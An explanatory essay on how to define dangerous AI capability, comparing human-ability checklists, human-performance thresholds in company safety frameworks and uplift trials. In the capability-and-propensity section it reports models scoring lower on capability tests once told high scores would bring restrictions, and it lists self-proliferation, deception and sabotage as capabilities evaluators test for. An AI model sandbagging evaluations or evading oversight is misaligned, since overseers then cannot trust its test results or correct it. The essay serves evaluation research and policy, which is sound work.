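# Should dangerous AI capability be defined by comparison with human minds?

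## What counts as a dangerous capability, and three ways people enter the definition

A company that trains a new AI model has to decide whether it is dangerous before selling access to it, and preferably before its own engineers start to rely on it. The company can release the model, release it with restrictions, keep it in-house, or stop and retrain. To choose, it needs a working definition of a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause severe harm. Lawmakers also need a definition so they can specify which models a law covers. Most proposed definitions involve people in some way, but the phrase "relative to humans" makes it easy to confuse the different ways they do so.

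The word "severe" has rough numbers attached. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) puts the scale at tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable upheaval such as a war between states. OpenAI's safety framework sets a lower threshold for casualties, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, and a similar one for economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only partial credit for this, in part because "thousands" doesn't specify how many.

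### Where a model's abilities come from

The models in question are mostly language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, to reduce the model's errors. Because developers don't program the abilities directly, they learn what a finished model can do by testing it, and they find some abilities they didn't intend.

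Pretraining is the first stage and usually takes the most computing power. The model predicts pieces of text across billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make its predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped guide. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

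Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces an answer, which gets a score from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This can make the model better at mathematics or coding, and it also shapes the model's habits.

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it do things such as browse the web, store information and run code. A user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, takes a step, reads the result and continues, with little or no supervision. The same model may therefore be able to do much more as an agent than in a chat window.

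### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to find out how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how far it has the propensity to do so. A capability is what a system can do, while a propensity is what it "tends" to do, in the wording of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). For example, a chatbot may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never do so.

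Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or machine can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Because the definition covers both, it leaves open whether people should be the standard of comparison. The conditions matter because a model can perform better under some than others. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could make it markedly better at some tasks, without any change to its weights. Tests without this prompting would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

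In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for a program, but the definition helps with interpreting low test scores. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, those scores are evidence of what the models tend to do but leave open what they can do.

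The two notions also behave differently in mathematics. Psychologists who design tests often model the chance that a person answers a question correctly as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance never falls as ability rises, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty. With a = 1, the chance is about 88% when ability is two units above the difficulty and about 12% when it is two units below.

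That curve does not suit propensities, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out, since a system can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, so both get it wrong. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

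P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The full model also steepens the curves when the range is narrow. If b_u goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out, leaving the ordinary ability formula. In this treatment, a capability is the special case of a tendency that can't be too strong for the task. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the model on six families of language models, propensities and capabilities together predicted the results better than either alone.

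"Success" here means doing the task well, even if the task is harmful. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its own propensities are bad. Because the rule assumes the worst about propensity, the classification depends only on capability. Good evidence about propensity matters later, as part of the case for releasing such a model anyway.

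When they discuss how people might lose control of AI systems, Bengio and colleagues also consider the deployment environment, meaning what the system is for, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers similarly requires them to consider a model's propensities and "affordances", roughly the opportunities its surroundings give it, as well as its capabilities.

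### Evaluations and thresholds

In their 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues describe an evaluation as an "empirical assessment of a model's properties". It can be a fixed set of scored questions, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into, or a week-long search for problems by an expert. They listed nine dangerous capabilities worth testing for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). They called the list incomplete and thought the riskiest cases would combine several of these capabilities.

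Evaluations are better at showing that an ability is present than absent. If a model breaks into the test network, it can break into networks of that kind, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, need a better prompt or better tools, or have held back.

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards or a halt, so it links the result to a decision. Thresholds are usually written as conditions. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitor use before going further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define thresholds that trigger stronger controls.

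Developers want to limit risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They use capability as a proxy because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in company frameworks. The mathematics above suggests that capability limits are also simpler to set, since one threshold is enough for a capability, whereas a propensity can go wrong in both directions and may need two.

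None of this yet settles how to describe the level. That is where people come in.

### Profile, performance and target

Imagine a system, the flaw-finder, that reads the source code of any program and lists its security flaws, each with a short script for exploiting it. It does this better than any human specialist but is poor at everything else. It cannot keep up a conversation past the second sentence, plan a week's shopping, or reliably predict what a person will believe or want.

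On one reading, asking whether the flaw-finder is dangerous "relative to humans" means comparing its cognitive profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of task, with a person's. It plainly doesn't have the same set of abilities as a person. An evaluator who scored it on a checklist of human mental abilities would give it a low mark on almost every item.

On another reading, the question is whether the system performs a particular task as well as people do. To answer it, the evaluator needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on that task. The system is better than the best people at finding flaws but worse than a small child at conversation. Real results are often reported this way. At a large cybersecurity contest in 2025, one AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts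 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release. The same kind of skill can also be reported without comparing it to people's. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That figure would mean the same if no human had ever looked at the code, but a reader can't tell from it whether 77% is a lot.

On the remaining reading, people are the target, and a capability is dangerous if the system can harm them. The flaw-finder cannot choose a victim or write a ransom note, but a criminal gang can do both. The gang was missing a list of holes in hospital software, which the flaw-finder can provide. Shevlane and colleagues noted that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply the abilities a model lacks. People are also the target in OpenAI's count of deaths and injuries and in the EU AI Act, whose *Recital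 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* refers to major accidents and serious consequences for public health and safety.

The flaw-finder has nothing like a human profile, but it performs far above people on one task and can do them great harm. Someone who rejects the human profile as a yardstick can therefore still compare a system's performance with people's and consider the harm it could do to them. A performance comparison needs only one task and some people who have attempted it, and requires no assumptions about how the rest of the system is organised. A chess rating, for example, ranks a program against human players without implying that it resembles them in any other way. Considering harm to people requires no comparison of abilities. For example, we usually measure how bad a flood was by counting the people it killed, although a flood has no abilities to compare with theirs.

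How well a system performs compared with humans also doesn't determine how much it can harm them. If the flaw-finder were half as good as a human specialist but cheap enough to run ten thousand copies overnight, it would fall short of the human baseline on any single program, but it might still do enormous damage. If it had its full skill but worked only on a type of software nobody has used for thirty years, it would outperform every living specialist and threaten no one.

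Some familiar terms mix these senses. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition uses human performance as the standard for each task and also requires nearly the full breadth of human abilities, so the flaw-finder would never qualify. By contrast, they define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which concerns the effect on whoever is deceived and leaves open how the deceiver works internally.

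Whether training could produce a system as lopsided as the flaw-finder is a factual question. Actual systems are broader, though Bengio and colleagues called their abilities "jagged," based on evidence published before December 2025. The leading models of that time could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

### Five positions

The main positions on how to define dangerous capability differ in which of these references to people they keep.

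- Evaluators should score an AI system on a checklist of human mental abilities, drawn from psychologists' theories of human ability, and judge from the resulting profile how close it is to being dangerous.
- Developers and lawmakers should set thresholds by human performance, so that safeguards apply once a system does a hazardous task as well as people of some stated level of skill.
- Research on animals shows that minds organised quite differently from ours can solve problems flexibly, so a human checklist might miss a hazard that comes with an unfamiliar profile.
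- The line should rest on a species-neutral measure, meaning a measure of general ability whose definition mentions no human or animal performance.
- The definition should be effect-based, so that a system counts as dangerous because of the harm it could bring about, whatever abilities produce it.

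## The case for a checklist of human mental abilities

Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century and studied which abilities the tests have in common, so an evaluator who wants a checklist of human abilities can take one from this research instead of inventing it. There is a serious case for using such a list to identify dangerous AI, although psychologists did not develop it for that purpose.

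### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many test scores. Suppose a thousand people take twenty tests. Those with large vocabularies tend to do well on general knowledge, and those who can rotate shapes in their heads tend to do well on paper-folding puzzles, but the link between vocabulary and shape rotation is weaker. Factor analysis models a person's score on test j as

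x_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + e_j.

Each f is the person's level on one hidden factor. Each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the test score depends on that factor, and e is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. The analyst looks for a small set of factors whose loadings reproduce the correlations among all twenty tests.

In people, the factors are themselves correlated, so analysts can run the same procedure on them, which produces the theory's layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning with unfamiliar material, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The top layer is a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation across all the tests. Machines' scores may or may not correlate in the same way.

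In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow it, at least implicitly. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes, however, that researchers continually reorganise the model.

Another limitation of factor analysis is that it finds only the dimensions on which people differ. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree does not show up in the correlations, so a list built only from these factors could omit one that all people share and a machine lacks.

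### Ten domains with ten points each

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors used Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). The co-authors included Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory. They defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They scored ten domains of ability, worth 10% each, and divided each domain's points among narrower abilities.

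| Domain | An example of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
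| Working memory | Adding a number to a short list, then reversing the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil, and not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Picking out the same shape after a rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
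| Speed | Drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and its GPT-5 scored zero in one, but the domain totals don't show every gap. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It also scored zero for visual reasoning, for adapting to an unstated rule, and on seven of the ten speed tests.

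Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks that anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game than one from a fixed set of questions, since a company can train its model on the questions or close copies of them. It also means that two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which can hide a crippling weakness.

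### Google DeepMind's version

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more widely. Eight of the ten are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

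Under their protocol, an evaluator gives the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The evaluator works out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. In this framework, a system that scores above the median on nine faculties and below it on one still has a significant cognitive weakness.

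So far this is a plan for measurement. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public Google competition to build the missing tests.

The published scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and there were newer results for at least one of the ten domains, on-the-spot reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records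 that this was true on 96% of levels. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. GPT-5's 57% is therefore best read as describing one model from 2025.

### Why a human profile might be a warning sign

Humans are the only minds known to have reshaped the world on a large scale. They have cleared forests, built cities and made nuclear weapons, using reasoning, language, lasting memory and an understanding of one another. It is hard to know which of these abilities were essential, but a system with all of them has a set that was once enough, at least for creatures with hands who could work together in large numbers. Research on animals can help show whether a different set would also be enough, but it doesn't change the fact that this set was enough for humans.

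The argument gives a reason to worry about a system that has every ability on the checklist. But showing that these abilities are together sufficient for danger doesn't show that each one is necessary, so a defender of the checklist needs further arguments for treating a low score as reassuring.

One argument for a checklist is that human institutions are built around human skills. Someone who wants to buy a hazardous chemical has to read a catalogue, open an account, answer the supplier's questions and remember the answers when the supplier calls back the following week. A system with the full set of human abilities could handle every step without any change to the process. A system with large gaps would get stuck wherever a step required an ability it lacked. Burnell and colleagues similarly expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real-world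 tasks that most people can do.

Long-term memory is the most concrete case. Many harmful plans take time. Breaking into a power company's network, for example, might take months of learning who works there, which passwords have failed and what the defenders have noticed. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that the models of the time were "frozen" after training, so they retained nothing from one session to the next. Developers got round this by giving the model a long record to read at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a zero for memory storage would suggest that a model would struggle with a months-long attack, however well it did at mathematics.

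A missing ability is less reassuring if someone can easily supply it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests, AGI Society reports. Keeping track of earlier reasoning evidently mattered a great deal, which supports the idea that a missing form of memory can hold a system back. The adapter preserved information only within a single test, which is much easier than remembering for months, so the result doesn't settle whether added software could let a system sustain a long attack. But it does show that a score can depend heavily on the software around the model, which is why Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools.

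A checklist can also help with hazards that nobody has thought of. A developer who tests whether a model can hack or help with bioweapons learns about those two hazards. A sudden rise in the model's planning or social cognition would be relevant to many others, including unforeseen ones. On this view, the resulting profile of abilities works like a routine blood test, which can prompt a doctor to look further without identifying a disease.

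The list also has a more practical advantage for regulators, because it is hard for companies to manipulate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares families of AGI definitions by how well an outside party could use them to determine whether a system qualifies. It gives the CHC-based definition the highest rating for being testable, for requiring breadth and for stating who the comparison is with. Psychologists fixed the domains before the dispute about AI began, so a company can't quietly drop one in which its model fails. The company still has some discretion, since someone has to adapt the human tests to machines and choose how much each domain counts.

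### What changes when the score is used for danger

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues offer their framework for defining general intelligence as a measure of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate definitions for "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. Burnell and colleagues treat propensities as a separate subject and warn that cognitive tests can't replace tests of a system in its intended setting.

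Anyone who reads a low score as a sign of safety therefore adds assumptions that these researchers didn't make:

- Severe harm requires most of the abilities on the list.
- Neither people nor tools will supply the ones that are missing.
- The points reflect how much each ability contributes to harm. Under the current weights, transcribing speech is worth 4%, the same as induction.
- The tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

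The flaw-finder, the imaginary system that finds security holes and can do little else, is a counterexample to the first two, because a criminal gang could supply the abilities it lacks.

A definition meant to settle whether AGI has arrived should avoid false alarms, but Aguilera Briones points out that one meant to trigger protection early can reasonably tolerate them. If protection started only when a system had mastered all ten domains, it would start late. A regulator could set the trigger lower, at 60% for example, but would then need evidence connecting that number to some harm. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have not yet established how individual faculties relate even to ordinary real-world performance.

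### Penalising uneven profiles

An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind with no long-term memory shouldn't count as half general because it is excellent at mathematics. The alternative is to score "coherence", meaning competence in every domain at once. It uses a family of averages called generalised means:

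M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

Here s_1 to s_n are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula is defined by its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

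On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, while the table above gives 57%.) Fourati notes that the lower figures are closer to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. This comparison covers very few models, and many other formulas would also have produced lower numbers.

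The score also depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, 10^(−6). GPT-5 has one zero among its ten domains, and its geometric mean comes out at 16%. If the replacement number were 100 times larger, the same domain scores would give a geometric mean of about 25%, higher by a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.6.

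The bigger problem for judging danger is that systems with very different abilities can have the same ordinary average. For example, if System A scores 50 in all ten domains and System B scores 90 in five and 10 in the other five, both average 50.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | √(90 × 10) = 30 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |
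| Coherence score | 50 | about 31.5 |

The coherence score ranks B well below A. Suppose an attack on a water company's computers requires only scores of at least 80 in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and working memory. If those are B's five strengths, B can carry out the attack and A can't, despite the ranking. The coherence score would rank them correctly if the attack instead required at least 40 in every ability, because then A could carry it out and B couldn't.

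So the ranking indicates danger only for harms that need the full range of abilities. One example might be harm from a system that acts alone for months, earning money and avoiding detection. For a narrow attack with human accomplices, a score that penalises unevenness is a worse warning than the ordinary average, and even the average does not distinguish the two systems. The full profile would distinguish them if the evaluator knew which five abilities the attack needed.

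### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

All of this takes the domain scores at face value. A test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in different groups. A simple model of a person's score on one test question is

x = τ + λθ + e,

where θ is the ability that the test is meant to measure, τ is the question's baseline, λ is how strongly the score responds to the ability, and e is chance. If τ and λ are the same for people and machines, then a person and a machine with equal ability will get the same score on average. If they differ, a gap in scores may reflect the question rather than the ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

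Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, can mislead evaluators when given to AI models. Test takers see a grid of patterns and pick the one that completes it. AI models did worse than most people when they saw the images. When they got the same problems as written descriptions, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people, according to Khoja and Hiscott. People with normal eyesight mostly get answers wrong because they reason poorly, but these models often did so because they couldn't make out the picture. An evaluator who used only the images would have recorded weak reasoning in systems that reasoned well, which is a serious mistake if the aim is to spot danger.

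A test's long record of use with people can't rule out such mistakes. Aguilera Briones argues that this record shows examiners can apply the test consistently, but doesn't show that the adapted questions measure the same property in a machine. It also doesn't show that two machines with different memory, tools or prompts have taken the same test.

The clearest failures so far involve personality and attitudes. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People's scores on the two kinds of statement were strongly negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' scores were positively correlated (0.61 to 0.81), so a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language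 Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in practical tasks.

Evidence about ability tests is more limited. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes CHC-style tests of eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an IQ of about 121 under one standard scoring method and about 81 under another. The paper presents such results as evidence against applying CHC to language models. But a gap that large could also come from a fault in the study's scoring, so it is weak evidence about the theory.

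Defenders of the checklist can reply that ability questions have right answers, so a model can't score high by agreeing with everything, as it can on a questionnaire. They can also argue that full invariance is a demanding standard. GYROval notes that researchers who compare cultures dispute whether full invariance is necessary, and that the human survey it examines fails the strictest version of the test even between human populations. Evaluators can also catch errors like the one with Raven's matrices by presenting the same problem in several formats, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

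The most important reply is that the checklist needn't make claims about what goes on inside the machine. Burnell and colleagues score what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. A model that can plan a complicated trip has that ability whether or not it plans as a person would. On this reading, a profile summarizes which tasks the system can and can't do, and evaluators can check directly whether the profile predicts performance on other tasks.

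This is a good defence of high scores, but it weakens the argument about missing faculties. The claim that a system without long-term memory can't carry out a months-long attack assumes that a system scoring zero on memory tests would fail at any task requiring memory. If the zero means only that the system failed those particular tests, it might still manage the attack another way. To treat the low score as reassuring, a developer would need to test the system on long tasks of the kind the attack involves, with the tools an attacker would have.

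## The case for thresholds set by human performance

A developer that has to test a system on the hazardous task anyway can set its limit on that task and ignore the system's other abilities. The developer still has to decide what level of performance is too dangerous, and usually defines it by comparison with a person. Safeguards apply once the system can bring a beginner up to a dangerous standard, do a rare expert's part of the job, or replace a researcher. A system can reach these thresholds without remembering, planning or seeing as a person does.

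The main argument for setting thresholds by human performance is that much of our safety already depends on what most people can't do. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in the world would start a pandemic if they could, and one in 10,000 of them has the skill. That makes one capable attacker. If an AI system then brings the skill within reach of anyone with a science degree, and one in ten of the group has such a degree, there are 1,000 capable attackers. This can happen even if the system knows nothing that existing experts don't.

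### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026. Some of their thresholds refer to a human level and others don't.

| Human comparison | Threshold | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Help to a novice | The model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic |
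| Parity with an expert | The model could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new weapons of this kind | Anthropic |
| Replacement of researchers | The model could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Anthropic |
| Past pace of research | AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, and automation is a plausible cause | Anthropic |
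| None | A model that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive systems, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Anthropic |
| None | The model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (High) or open "unprecedented new pathways" (Critical) | OpenAI |
| None | The model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards | Google DeepMind |

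OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's general definitions of dangerous capability refer only to harm. Evaluators use a human comparison to decide whether a particular model fits them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI measures High capability in AI self-improvement against the effect of giving each of its researchers a strong engineer as an assistant.

Anthropic specifies its expert threshold in footnotes. The team using the model has, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks expertise that only a small number of people have, perhaps hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

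That fixed year matters because small gains can compound across releases. If Anthropic compared each new model with people using the previous one, and each release made people 30% more effective, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would make people almost 14 times as effective (1.3^10 ≈ 13.8).

The threshold for the pace of research is also higher than it sounds, because doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and better methods together gave a ninefold gain in a normal year, Anthropic would look for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

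### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. To measure it, researchers recruit beginners and split them at random into two groups, only one of which can use the AI. Both groups attempt the same job. Without random assignment, the keenest people might choose the AI and make it look more useful than it is. Researchers often give the result as a ratio:

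risk ratio = share who succeed with AI / share who succeed without it.

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice as large a share succeeded with it as without it.

Such trials used to be rare and small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial tested only planning, and someone with a good plan may still fail to carry it out in the lab.

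*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, working in a real laboratory. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

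The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a serious reduction in success to more than a doubling.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

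The smaller outcomes suggest some benefit from AI. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

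The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, even though such models beat experts on written biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst case, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

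Anthropic's novice threshold refers to "significant" help without giving a ratio, and Hong and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on how much uplift is meaningful. Even if a later trial established a ratio of exactly 1.4, reasonable people could disagree about whether the model had met the threshold.

### Two biology judgements from 2026

Anthropic calls its novice threshold CB-1 and its expert threshold CB-2. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

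In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the company's results. Participants had used the model in two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

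The model saved a great deal of time but often showed poor judgement. CB-2 concerns a substitute for a world-class specialist, whom a team wants in large part for judgement about which ideas will work. An assistant without that judgement falls short of the threshold, however much time it saves.

A model that falls below a threshold set by human performance may still be dangerous. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the year, it placed the model below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore add to the risk from expert teams before it can replace an expert. Defenders of human thresholds can answer that a series of thresholds deals with this, because the CB-1 safeguards already apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable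 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, the public version, as the same model as Mythos 5.2 with strong biology safeguards.

Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher score would have triggered CB-2. Mowshowitz doubts that the current method would catch a sudden improvement in advance, since each model does a little better than the last and someone has to decide whether that is enough to cross the threshold. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

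### METR's time horizon

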